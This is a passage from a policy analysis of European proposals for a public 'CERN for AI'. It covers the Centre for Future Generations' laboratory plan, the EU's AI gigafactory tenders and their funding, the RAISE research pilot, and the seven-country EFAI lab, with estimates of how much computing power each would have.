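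The Centre proposes agreeing on the rules in advance. A safety framework would state which dangerous abilities require stronger protection before a model's release, and a second plan would state when the laboratory needs closer supervision. The 25% minimum and the two expert boards should also help. But the boards mostly advise, and the final decision on a major release would rest with governments that had paid for the model and might profit from it. The Centre itself complains that "toothless non-profit boards" have failed to restrain the heads of AI companies. Giving the Scaling and Deployment Board a veto over dangerous releases would be a simple improvement.

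The plan would reduce the risk of relying on imported chips but not remove it. The Centre for Future Generations would buy chips and keep them in Europe, because renting them from foreign cloud companies would leave the laboratory dependent on those companies. It would also accept equivalent chips from a supplier other than Nvidia, and the blueprint includes research on new hardware. If Washington banned exports, the laboratory could keep using the chips it had, but it would need to replace them within about four years and couldn't easily do so. Research begun at the same time would be unlikely to produce a European substitute by then.

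Hiring might be harder than buying chips. EuroHPC, the Centre's model for setting up the laboratory quickly, recruited only 21 people in 2023 and ended the year with 36. The laboratory would need more than 80 times as many. The Centre proposes hiring a few famous scientists first to attract others, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. It also proposes high pay, plenty of computing power and an executive director free to hire quickly.

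These are good ideas, and the law would allow them. But Petropoulos and colleagues note that earlier joint undertakings, including EuroHPC, voluntarily adopted restrictive hiring rules. Governments that have to defend an average of €500,000 per employee to their voters may choose such rules again. If hiring is slow, billions of euros' worth of chips will lose value while the laboratory looks for people to use them, although it could rent out some of the chips.

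Finally, governments would have to agree on where to put the laboratory, how to fund it and how to divide the votes. Most would gain something from the Centre's plan, which includes several computing campuses, research programmes in many countries, a share of the profits and more votes for those that pay more. The Centre also proposes a chair with enough political skill to prevent delays. It considers moving funds within the EU budget an unrealistic way to raise the whole sum, so it suggests joint borrowing, as in the pandemic, or contributions from the Commission, member states and companies.

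EuroHPC's ten months are a poor guide here, because its founders were sharing out about €1 billion and didn't need to put most of the staff in one city. Governments will compete harder to host the laboratory the more money and prestige it offers. EFAI's starting sum is about a thirtieth of what the Centre asked for.

### A unit for testing other developers' models

The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 plan includes a unit that would examine other developers' models, called RAID (Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure). RAID would be in the upper security tier. It would collect outside reports of AI threats, evaluate frontier models and warn the relevant national authorities. For example, it would pass a report of an AI-assisted cyberattack to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but handle deceptive or autonomous behaviour by AI systems itself. The Centre wanted RAID to have in-house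 experts like those of the UK AISI, and to be trusted by both governments and industry.

RAID would be independent of regulators so that companies would be less afraid to report problems. But it wouldn't be independent of the laboratory, which would build and sell its own models, so developers would worry about helping a competitor, as they would with the CLAIRE hub's visitors. The plan also gives RAID no legal right to demand a model, so it would have to rely on companies' goodwill.

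The 2025 blueprint describes the laboratory's boards, directors and expert panels in detail, but RAID is not among them. The Scaling and Deployment Board would check the laboratory's own safety rules, not other developers' models. Cost can't explain the omission, since 100 testers at the Centre's average of €500,000 each would cost €50 million a year, less than half a percent of the budget. But the testers would probably need a separate organisation, with its own director and no models to sell, for other governments to rely on their findings.

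## The AI gigafactories: shared computing power without a shared laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations wanted chips and scientists in one organisation, but the Commission started with the chips. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, most of it from private investors. The plan would put €20 billion of this into AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. She called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI".

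### 77 proposals and a moving deadline

The European Commission first asked informally who might want to build a gigafactory. It received 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, with more than €230 billion of proposed investment in total. Von der Leyen called the response overwhelming, but these early proposals did not commit anyone to building a gigafactory.

The EU amended EuroHPC's regulation in January 2026 to widen its mandate so that it could support gigafactories. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the new rules let EuroHPC and the member states either pay for part of the equipment or promise to buy an equivalent amount of computing time once a gigafactory was running, and they chose the second option.

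A notice from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking had given February 2026 as the earliest date for the call for bids. The call opened on 30 July. The EU and its member states are offering up to €10 billion for up to seven gigafactories, and hope that private investors will add at least €20 billion. In *Sliby vs. realita*, the Czech journalist Sedlák points out that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion itself.

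Bids were originally due on 12 November. Three weeks before that, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received none and had moved the deadline to 3 December. Companies rarely bid for a multi-billion-euro project weeks early, so the drop from 77 proposals to no bids is weak evidence of how many will eventually compete.

The deadline then moved again. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets a new date of 4 February 2027 for the four smaller gigafactories, because some governments had not finished the budget procedures needed to commit their share. EuroHPC also told anyone who had already started or submitted a bid for either size of gigafactory to submit it again through a new link. The deadline for the three larger gigafactories is now 30 December,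 according to unnamed sources in El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The extra weeks are meant to give bidders time to prepare.

Both competitions were therefore still open in early December 2026. The Commission expects to choose winners early in 2027 and see the first construction begin that year. Each winner must start operating within 18 months of signing its contract, so the first gigafactory will probably open in 2028.

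Some bidders are losing patience. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company, is building a large data centre near Prague and wants to expand it into a gigafactory. The project's manager, Jan Kavalírek, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional, and that Europe needed to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork.

### Who would build and own a gigafactory

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) allows bids from a single company or from a group of companies, investors and public bodies. Spain's group, for example, consists of the national government, the government of Catalonia, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, the telephone company Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. EuroHPC prefers that a group set up a new company for the project before it bids.

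The group's coordinator must be under European control, and the gigafactory must be in an EU member state. Companies from other OECD countries, including the United States, can join the group but can't lead it. A group can bid only if the host country has promised in writing to pay its share.

EuroHPC will rank the bids and sign contracts with the top bidders, as far as its budget allows. The winners will raise the money, buy the chips, put up the buildings and pay the running costs. They will own the gigafactories, not the EU, although a public body can hold a stake, as in the Spanish plan. A public governance body will have to approve any major change in a gigafactory's ownership, finances or purpose.

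There are two sizes of gigafactory, and each will grow in two phases:

| | Smaller gigafactories | Larger gigafactories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase one | 25,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
| Minimum size in phase two | 75,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| EU money per project in phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project in phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
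| EU money plus equal national money, both phases | up to €1 billion | up to €2 billion |

The chip numbers are in units of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. A newer chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two, so a gigafactory with modern equipment could reach the minimum with far fewer than 100,000 chips. The minimum is about four times the capacity of JUPITER, Europe's most powerful public AI supercomputer, which EuroHPC JU puts at about 24,000 H100s. According to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), the seven new centres will more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 smaller centres.

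The seven gigafactories together may have less computing power than the Centre for Future Generations wanted for a single laboratory. At their minimum sizes, they would have the combined equivalent of 600,000 H100s. The Centre's plan included 400,000 newer chips, each roughly twice as fast as an H100, or the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s.

### What the public would get for its money

The EU and the member states would be customers, paying regularly for computing time at a price agreed in advance, for five years after a gigafactory opens. They would pay nothing until the gigafactory had passed a technical inspection, which protects taxpayers if construction runs late or over budget. It also means the owners must finance all of phase one before they receive any public money.

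EuroHPC JU limits the EU's purchases to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and member states must at least match the EU's share. If they match it exactly, public purchases could cover about a third of the equipment. Buildings, site preparation and running costs don't count towards the limit.

The limit makes the headline figures hard to reconcile. An average gigafactory would cost about €4.3 billion (€30 billion divided by seven), in line with EuroHPC's estimate of at least €4–5 billion. But a larger gigafactory would receive the full €1 billion from the EU only if its computing equipment alone cost €5.9 billion. All seven would receive their maximum only if their equipment cost €29.4 billion in total, which would leave almost nothing of the €30 billion for buildings and power supplies. So either private investors will put in much more than €20 billion, or the public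 contribution will be less than €10 billion.

EuroHPC doesn't reserve a fixed share of the chips for public use. How much computing time public money buys will depend on the prices in the winning bids. Suppose a larger gigafactory charges €2 per GPU-hour (one chip running for one hour). In phase one, €200 million from the EU and €200 million from member states, spread over five years, would buy 40 million GPU-hours a year. That is enough to run about 4,600 chips day and night, or 11% of the minimum 40,000. At €4 per GPU-hour, the share would fall to 6%. If phase two were fully funded and the money were also spread over five years, the public would get about 23% of 100,000 chips at the lower price.

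The real price could be higher, because it will include software and support. EuroHPC will divide its first purchases between ready-made environments where scientists and developers can build and train their own models, and finished AI models for public bodies and small companies to use in their work. The larger gigafactories will start with 60% of the first service and 40% of the second, and the smaller ones with half of each.

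The owners can sell the remaining computing time to companies in Europe or elsewhere. They must screen all users, and the public governance body must approve access for any foreign customer that might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. EuroHPC or a member state can ask for many chips at once for a very large job, such as training a big model. But the owners only have to do their best to provide them, and would schedule public work alongside their commercial customers' work.

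This is a sensible way to get a lot of equipment built with limited public money, but it is much less useful for a public laboratory that needs to train a large model on a fixed schedule. The laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would have controlled all its chips, whereas the public users of a gigafactory would at first control perhaps a tenth of its chips.

### How firm is the money?

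Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion had been committed when the call opened. This is the EU's contribution to phase one, and it comes from a budget that ends in 2027. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its next budget, which governments and the European Parliament still have to agree on.

Supporters can reply that the EU cannot legally promise money from a budget that doesn't exist yet, and that member states must at least double whatever it spends. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, describes the public money as a catalyst, meant to reduce risk for private investors rather than pay for everything, and a guaranteed customer does make it easier to borrow.

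But a cautious bank will probably count only the firm part. With equal national contributions, that comes to €200 million for a smaller gigafactory and €400 million for a larger one, or 5–9% of the average €4.3 billion. The guarantee covers a larger share of phase one, which will cost less than the finished gigafactory. Even so, investors who want to build at full size have to bet on a political negotiation as well as on the market for AI.

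Some of the national money is uncertain too. Unfinished national budgets caused the latest delay to the competition for the smaller gigafactories. According to Agence Europe, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are taking part in that competition.

American companies don't have to wait for these negotiations. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Fortune reported in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At the exchange rate in McNeil's article, the whole gigafactory programme would cost about $34 billion, or eight weeks of Amazon's planned spending. An average gigafactory would cost about as much as Amazon planned to spend in eight days, and the EU's firm €1 billion equals about two days of that spending.

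The comparison is a little unfair, since Amazon's total is worldwide and includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but the European money will also be spread over several years. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI already had about 100,000 H100s at a single site in Memphis. A larger gigafactory does not have to reach that size until its second phase, perhaps in 2029.

The gigafactories' owners can build more than the minimum, but Europe is unlikely to catch up with the leading AI companies this way. That matters a great deal for training a frontier model, but much less for giving universities, hospitals and start-ups computing time they could not otherwise afford.

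### Whose chips, and whose customers?

The Commission wants the gigafactories to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, but most of their chips will almost certainly be American. It has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure that the winning bidders can buy what they need. Under the Czech bid, for example, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn would assemble Nvidia servers in the city of Pardubice.

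EuroHPC encourages bidders to add European chips in phase two, if good enough ones exist by then. It is stricter about software, expecting each gigafactory to be running European-controlled cloud and AI software within four years of opening. Putting software first is reasonable, because Europe has no substitute for Nvidia's best chips and waiting for one would leave its researchers with very little computing power. But it leaves the gigafactories as exposed to an American export ban as the Centre's laboratory would have been.

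A gigafactory needs customers for the computing time that the public sector doesn't buy, and bidders must show that they have some, for example through letters of intent. Open Future argues that the customers big enough to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose dominance the scheme is supposed to reduce. EuroHPC explicitly allows such companies to become major customers. They could run their own services on part of a gigafactory, and those services could be exempt from the rules that protect the rest of it from foreign control.

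EuroHPC can point out that a European coordinator will remain in charge of the gigafactory, that the screening of users will also cover whatever the cloud companies rent out, and that bidders must explain how they will win more European customers over time. Renting space to Microsoft is also better than leaving it empty. But a European-owned building full of American chips, rented mostly to American cloud companies, would add little to Europe's independence. The screening wouldn't prevent that, because it is mainly about security.

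Open Future also doubts that Europe needs computing centres of this size. It worries that the EU is betting on one kind of AI, which depends on enormous models, and that building these centres will push European researchers and companies towards it. Smaller, more specialised models might serve many of them better.

There is some evidence of demand. According to Sedlák, Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise together want to take tens of megawatts from the Czech gigafactory. A finished gigafactory must support at least 120 megawatts of computing equipment, or 150 for the larger kind, so two customers could use a substantial share of one. But the 77 proposals of 2025 are weak evidence of demand because they came from prospective builders of computing centres rather than prospective users.

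The price of computing time at the gigafactories may matter more than their size. McNeil cites a Commission report that found electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. A European start-up that cares mainly about cost may keep renting from an American company unless the public pays for its computing time. Buying time is a better deal for taxpayers than buying the machines would have been, because if start-ups stay away, the private owners would take most of the loss and the public would still get the hours it had paid for.

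### Machines without a research programme

The scheme does share one idea with CERN, that countries can together buy access to equipment few could afford alone. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly. Those that don't host a gigafactory can still buy time on one, so a researcher in Estonia could use chips in Spain if Estonia or the EU paid.

The gigafactories have little else in common with CERN. CERN's members pay for its accelerators every year, wherever the accelerators are. According to the EuroHPC JU notice, a country that has promised money for a gigafactory owes nothing if EuroHPC doesn't choose a site there, though it may support one in another country. The gigafactories will have engineers to keep the machines running and help customers use them, but the EU's contribution pays only for computing time, not for research posts, grants or a scientific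 director. No council like CERN's will set a shared research agenda for the seven sites.

The Commission could fairly answer that it has a separate programme, RAISE, for the science. Cheap computing time would also help many research groups that have good ideas but too few chips. That is a reason to build gigafactories, but it doesn't justify calling them a CERN, because the scheme is a joint contract to rent part of seven private computing centres.

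Testing is only a small part of the gigafactory plan. The gigafactories' ready-made AI services will include filters against unsafe outputs and tools for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act. These could help a hospital or ministry use AI more safely. But they are services for customers, and a company that checks its own product with a rented tool is not being independently examined.

The AI Office or a national safety institute could apply for computing time, since public authorities and researchers are among the intended users. It would have to draw on the EU's or a member state's share, in competition with universities, start-ups and other public bodies. EuroHPC divides its initial purchases by type of service and sets aside no hours for testing. If a company offered a new model for examination only a few weeks before release and the chips were in use, the model might not be tested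 in time.

EuroHPC could solve this cheaply. In the example of the larger gigafactory, 1% of the public share would be 400,000 GPU-hours a year, which would cost €800,000 at €2 per GPU-hour. EuroHPC and the member states could reserve that much at each site for safety research and testing, and release any unused hours to other researchers. They could also require anyone who trains a very large model with publicly funded time to let the AI Office examine it before release. The phase-two contracts would be a good place for both rules, because nobody has signed them yet.

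Neither rule would give Europe access to the American models that most need testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own suppliers of computing power and do not need to rent a European gigafactory.

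## RAISE: linking existing institutions instead of building a new one

The gigafactories supply chips but no scientists. The Commission's programme for AI science, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), has a pilot budget of about €108 million and no laboratory of its own.

In April 2025 the Commission announced that von der Leyen's promised European AI Research Council would take the form of RAISE, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission opens consultation on AI in Science* (2025). RAISE is less like CERN than like the distributed institute that the Commission's scientific advisers had recommended in 2024, with researchers in many places instead of at a single site. It also differs from a research council, which usually lets scientists decide what to fund. In RAISE, the Commission writes the calls for proposals and picks the winners with the help of outside experts.

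### Using AI and studying AI

*A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (European Commission, 2025) gives RAISE two jobs. One is AI for science, which means using AI as a research tool, for example to predict the shapes of proteins. The other is the science of AI (the Commission calls it "science for AI"), which means studying AI itself and includes safety research. AI for science may be very useful, but building a model that predicts the properties of battery materials doesn't teach researchers how to tell whether a chatbot is deceiving its user.

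Most of the pilot's money goes to AI for science. The budgets of its five main calls for proposals add up to €107.8 million, which fits the official total. The amounts in the table come from EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), the Hungarian research office NKFIH, the Portuguese innovation agency ANI's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science* (2025), Digital-AI-Finance's slides for applicants (2026), and Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, a guide to one of the calls.

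| Call | Job | Budget (€ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated laboratories | AI for science | 33.0 |
| Doctoral networks | AI for science | 30.0 |
| Network of leading AI laboratories | Science of AI | 17.0 |
| Network for materials science | AI for science | 15.0 |
| Networks for agriculture and environmental pollution | AI for science | 12.8 |
| **Total** | | **107.8** |

The science of AI gets about 16% of the pilot, and none of the five calls is for a network on AI safety.

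The pilot is also small compared with what the EU already spends. Horizon Europe put €1.6 billion into AI in 2025, including about €700 million for AI in science. Spread over two years, the pilot's budget is about 3% of that €1.6 billion per year. The EU had already spent more than €100 million on nine older networks of excellence in AI.

### From a call to a grant

Each call describes the research the Commission wants. Groups of universities and institutes then write proposals, outside experts score them, and the Commission funds the best. The two thematic calls are for leading European laboratories that will work together on one scientific field. At least half the members of each group should have a record of developing new AI tools for research, according to CORDIS's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science (RAISE pilot) (RIA)*.

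The only RAISE grant for studying AI itself went to a proposal with little competition. The call for the science of AI drew four proposals, two of which the Commission rejected on formal grounds. The winner scored 12.5 points out of 15. Another topic in the same round drew 105 proposals, and the winners there needed at least 14.5. The science of AI call may have drawn so few because the Commission wanted a group of Europe's leading AI institutes, and there can't be many such groups.

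The winning institutes will have to write a five-year research agenda, supervise doctoral students together and invite other laboratories to collaborate. The full text of the call, in CORDIS's *Apply AI*, describes the result as a distributed "European AI Institute". The call contains no task on safety or on testing models. The institutes may put safety on their agenda, and the Commission wants basic research under RAISE to make AI "robust, safe and trustworthy", according to its strategy, but they could also spend all €17 million on making AI more capable.

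Ideal-ist expects the Commission to sign the grant around 15 December 2026, a year after publishing the call. That wait is normal for EU research funding and acceptable for a study of new materials, but far too long for a team that needs to examine a new AI model within weeks.

The doctoral networks are meant to train scientists who can use AI in their own fields. Universities had until 24 November 2026 to apply, so the first students are unlikely to start before 2027. CORDIS's *RAISE Doctoral Networks for AI in Science (RAISE pilot)* limits the scheme to AI in science, which probably rules out a student who wants to study deception in language models. That student would have a better chance with the group that won the science of AI grant, because it must also support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

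The largest sum connected with RAISE is for computing time. The Commission plans to spend up to €600 million from Horizon Europe on gigafactory access for scientists and start-ups, probably as part of the €1 billion the EU has already committed to the gigafactories. At €2 per GPU-hour, €600 million would keep about 6,800 chips running continuously for five years. But the first gigafactory will probably not open until 2028. Until then, researchers will have to rely mainly on EuroHPC's supercomputers, where selected EU projects get priority and don't need a second scientific review.

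### Who runs RAISE, and what exists so far

The Commission launched the pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. A project called SCIANCE, with about €3 million from the EU, is setting up a secretariat for the AI-for-science side. The European Science Foundation will host the secretariat, according to its announcement *SCIANCE project kicks off*. SCIANCE covers five areas: physics and astronomy, materials, life sciences, earth sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. It has no area for the study of AI itself. RAISE's working group on "trustworthy AI" is concerned with whether AI-assisted research is open, honest and reproducible, according to RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI*. These are real problems for science, but they have little to do with whether a frontier model is dangerous.

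The Commission also wants member states, companies and both groups of scientists to have a say in running RAISE, with advice from a board of leading academics. It planned to set up the board by the end of 2025. But it began looking for members in June 2026 and accepted applications until 4 September, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). By then the Commission had written the pilot's calls and most of the deadlines had passed, so the board's first real chance to influence the programme will be in the next phase.

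At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, the Commission opened three websites, the RAISE Hub, Forum and Observatory, and began collecting pledges from companies and foundations. The first pledges came from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the drug company Sanofi, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and two scientific publishers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Donors can offer money, chips, data, training or access to advanced models. Free access to a model would help a biologist, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone permission to look for dangerous abilities and publish what they find.

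RAISE's future after 2027 depends on the next EU budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. The European Commission said it would aim for "significant and dedicated financial support" for AI in science, but its strategy gives no sum for RAISE. The Commission also wants to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI, to more than €3 billion according to EUbusiness. Even a small part of that increase would make RAISE much larger than the pilot. The Commission will report by the end of 2027 on the strategy's progress, which is probably too late to affect the size of the next budget.

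### Two requests for something stronger

The Commission asked for outside opinions before it wrote the strategy. Two of the submissions, both from 2025, proposed a firmer structure than the one the Commission chose.

One proposal for RAISE came from four research organisations that European governments run together: CERN, the molecular biology laboratory EMBL, the astronomy organisation ESO, and ILL, which studies materials. Their paper, *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), offers their experience and their way of governing themselves as a foundation for RAISE. It proposes an AI Research Council to set the direction and oversee the work, and a small number of centres of excellence, some of them inside existing organisations like these four.

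The four organisations had a good case for hosting those centres, as well as an obvious interest in doing so. They already have staff, buildings and member governments used to paying for long projects. EMBL supplied the data that made possible AlphaFold, the protein-predicting system behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Commission planned for reserved computing time at the gigafactories, which the organisations had requested, but it chose networks over permanent centres and did not give RAISE a council with the powers they described.

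The Centre for Future Generations went further and asked the Commission to turn RAISE into the research side of the Centre's proposed CERN for AI. It argued that Europe's scientists and computers are too scattered for frontier research, which has advanced fastest at companies that brought together many of the best researchers and an enormous number of chips. It added that even DeepSeek, the Chinese company famous for training models cheaply, needed infrastructure worth billions of dollars. The Centre wanted RAISE to combine a central hub with outside programmes, as in its own plan, and to be independent of the Commission so that it could pay competitive salaries.

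The Centre also wanted RAISE to begin with safety and move towards applications as the science improved. It suggested topics that AI companies neglect, such as getting models to report their own reasoning accurately and preventing harm when many AI systems interact. Another was chips with built-in monitoring, which could help governments check whether others were keeping to an international AI agreement. Instead, five-sixths of the RAISE pilot is going to applications.

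### Why the Commission preferred a network

The European Commission also sees fragmentation as a problem, but expects to reduce it by coordinating laboratories where they are. It argues that AI for science needs people from different disciplines to work together, and that a programme built in phases can change as the technology does. It also has a practical reason for this approach, because national governments provide about 90% of public research funding in the EU and the Commission can achieve little without persuading them to align their own programmes with RAISE.

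Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, gave the most appealing version of the argument. As quoted in Science Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, she said RAISE would give a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw and a humanities scholar in Rome access to "world-class, large-scale AI". Her further claim that the United States and China lack a strategy and dedicated actions for AI in science is less convincing, because the Commission's own strategy, published a month before the launch, lists both among the countries with national initiatives in the field.

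The distributed form makes sense for most of what RAISE does, since a materials scientist needs to be near the instruments and colleagues in their own field. It makes less sense for the science of AI, where some of the work needs one close-knit team. A €17 million network for all of basic AI research is the kind of modest investment CLAIRE complained about in 2023. The Commission could have kept the distributed form for the applications and put the science of AI in one place.

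### CERN's own AI project

CERN itself has a large new AI project, but it is in physics. On 15 October 2026 CERN announced that it had signed a statement of intent with Mistral to build a "Large Physics Model", which The Brussels Times lists among the results of the RAISE pledging initiative. The partners will train the model on billions of simulated proton collisions. Physicists now use a long chain of programs to work out from a detector's signals which particles a collision produced. A single model could do the work of several of these programs, pick out unexpected signals and help judge designs for future detectors.

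CERN expects an upgraded collider to produce ten times as many collisions from about 2030, so better software would be very useful. The project's results are also easy to check, because physicists know which particles were in a simulated collision. Nobody has similar known answers for checking whether a general-purpose model will deceive its users next year. The partnership is a good example of AI for science, but it doesn't make CERN the kind of institution that proposals for a "CERN for AI" describe.

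### Could a network keep a permanent test team?

RAISE's grants are a poor way to pay for a new institution, because each grant ends and the doctoral students it supported leave. If the €17 million went entirely to salaries, it would employ 34 people for five years at an assumed €100,000 per person per year, leaving nothing for the research the Commission ordered.

RAISE's distributed structure is a smaller obstacle. It could put all its testers at one institute, as it has done with its secretariat at the European Science Foundation, and let laboratories elsewhere suggest new tests. The institute would need a budget that didn't depend on winning the next funding call. An organisation such as EMBL could sensibly host tests of biology models, since it has the expertise and its own treaty. But it would have to accept more secrecy than its commitment to open science normally allows.

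The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, is due to open a hub a little like this in 2027. It will work closely with the AI Office to evaluate AI models used in important areas of science. The hub could have permanent staff and could cover a gap in the law. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, yet the Commission warns that people could misuse powerful biology models. As planned, though, the hub would mainly assess how well scientific models perform and how far researchers can trust them. To test frontier models, it would need a wider mandate, specialists in areas such as cyberattacks and deception, and the cooperation of companies that have no obligation to RAISE.

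## The seven-country lab launched in December 2026

The Commission is helping seven governments create a laboratory, although it gave RAISE none of its own. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French president's office's announcement, describes a research laboratory that combines public computing power with private investment.

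EFAI will be a non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The governments would also supply 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). This figure is the least certain, because AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles and no person reads them before publication.

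### Where the billion comes from

The private commitments average €160 million a year, about a ninth of CERN's income. They would pay for 320 employees at the €500,000 each that the Centre for Future Generations budgeted for its own laboratory, with nothing left for other costs.

At least €200 million of the initial funding must come from somewhere else. The governments may have counted the value of their computing time. At €2 per GPU-hour, the first year's 100 million GPU-hours would be worth €200 million. If the governments counted all five years, they valued each hour at about €0.40, which is very low. Le Fil IA reports that the seven countries are pooling more than €1 billion as well as the GPU-hours, but the billion probably includes the private money, since Telecompaper describes the venture as public-private.

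Donors may also give less than they commit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion, but by its own later account received only about $130 million in donations. It then set up a profit-making arm to pay for chips and staff. EFAI is better protected than OpenAI was, because governments will supply the computing power, but it will still depend on donors for salaries.

Summaries of the launch don't name the donors or give a site, a director or a legal form. One member of the advisory committee is Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Eight large companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Siemens, promised AI projects at the same Paris summit. They would be natural donors, but Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* lists their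 projects separately from the seven-country venture. Money from Mistral would help fund research, but it would be awkward if EFAI ever wanted to test the models of Mistral's competitors.

### A plan from Berlin, eight months late

EFAI almost certainly grew out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission with nearly the same name, the European Frontier AI Initiative. The Commission announced that initiative in October 2025 and launched it in Berlin the following month, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. The launch took place at a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty, which the German Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* defines as less dependence on others, not self-sufficiency.

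The partners wanted to create the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world" and planned to open it by the end of March 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. In January the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that 30 leading researchers supported the plan and that the launch was still due in late March (Bertuzzi 2026, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). By February there was a list of possible research topics but no decision on funding, location or leadership, according to an internal document he reported on (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*).

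The lab launched about eight months late, with seven countries, up from the original two. That delay is short by the standards of European institutions, but AI developers typically replace their best models several times in that period.

The Commission was also using the initiative's name for other activities, including its AI Office's consultation of more than 100 experts. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises their advice. They thought the next one or two years could be decisive, and that Europe most urgently needed computing power and energy. Some also wanted Europe to back a few high-risk ideas, which is roughly what EFAI would do. But the experts stressed that private investment drives frontier AI. A laboratory with €160 million a year will not remove the obstacles they listed, such as the shortage of capital for growing companies.

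EFAI is not the only new scheme. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes a competition, opened by the Commission and EuroHPC in February 2026, for a single project to train a frontier model. According to the OECD, the German agency SPRIND is running a €125 million contest that will support up to ten teams for two years. SPRIND hopes that up to three of them will then be ready to raise €1 billion each. Funding several small projects is reasonable when nobody knows which approach will work. But all three schemes need the same few hundred researchers, and good researchers may prefer shares in a start-up to a salary from a non-profit.

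### How large a model could EFAI train?

One hundred million GPU-hours would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year. If the chips were H100s, they would have a little under half the capacity of the JUPITER supercomputer.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 of the calculations used in training every second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so a well-run job might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The whole yearly allocation then comes to:

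10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

Chips twice as fast would double the result. The table compares the result with estimates by the research group Epoch AI for three well-known models, and with the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk".

| | Training operations |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | about 3 × 10^23 |
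| AI Act threshold | 10^25 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | about 2 × 10^25 |
| **EFAI's whole allocation for one year** | **about 1.4 × 10^26** |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 |

EFAI could pass the legal threshold in 25 days if it used all its chips to train one model. It would need about three and a half years to match the computing power used to train Grok 4, and the leading models of late 2026 probably used more. The Centre says the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. If EFAI's budget stayed the same, the gap would grow another 12-fold in two years.

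These figures also assume that all the chips are in one place. If the seven countries each supplied an equal share from their own supercomputers, the largest training run could use only about 1,600 chips, and reaching the threshold would take almost six months. EFAI's founders could avoid this by booking a large part of one machine for a few months and using the others for smaller experiments.

For research, though, 100 million GPU-hours is a lot. It is enough for 100 experiments a year, each with more than four times the computing power that went into GPT-3. To find out whether a new kind of model is worth pursuing, researchers train it and a standard model at several sizes and compare how fast each improves with more computing power. They don't need a frontier-sized run until the end. But some designs that look good in small experiments fail at full scale, and EFAI would probably need a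 gigafactory or a rich partner to test them at that scale.

### Betting on a different kind of AI

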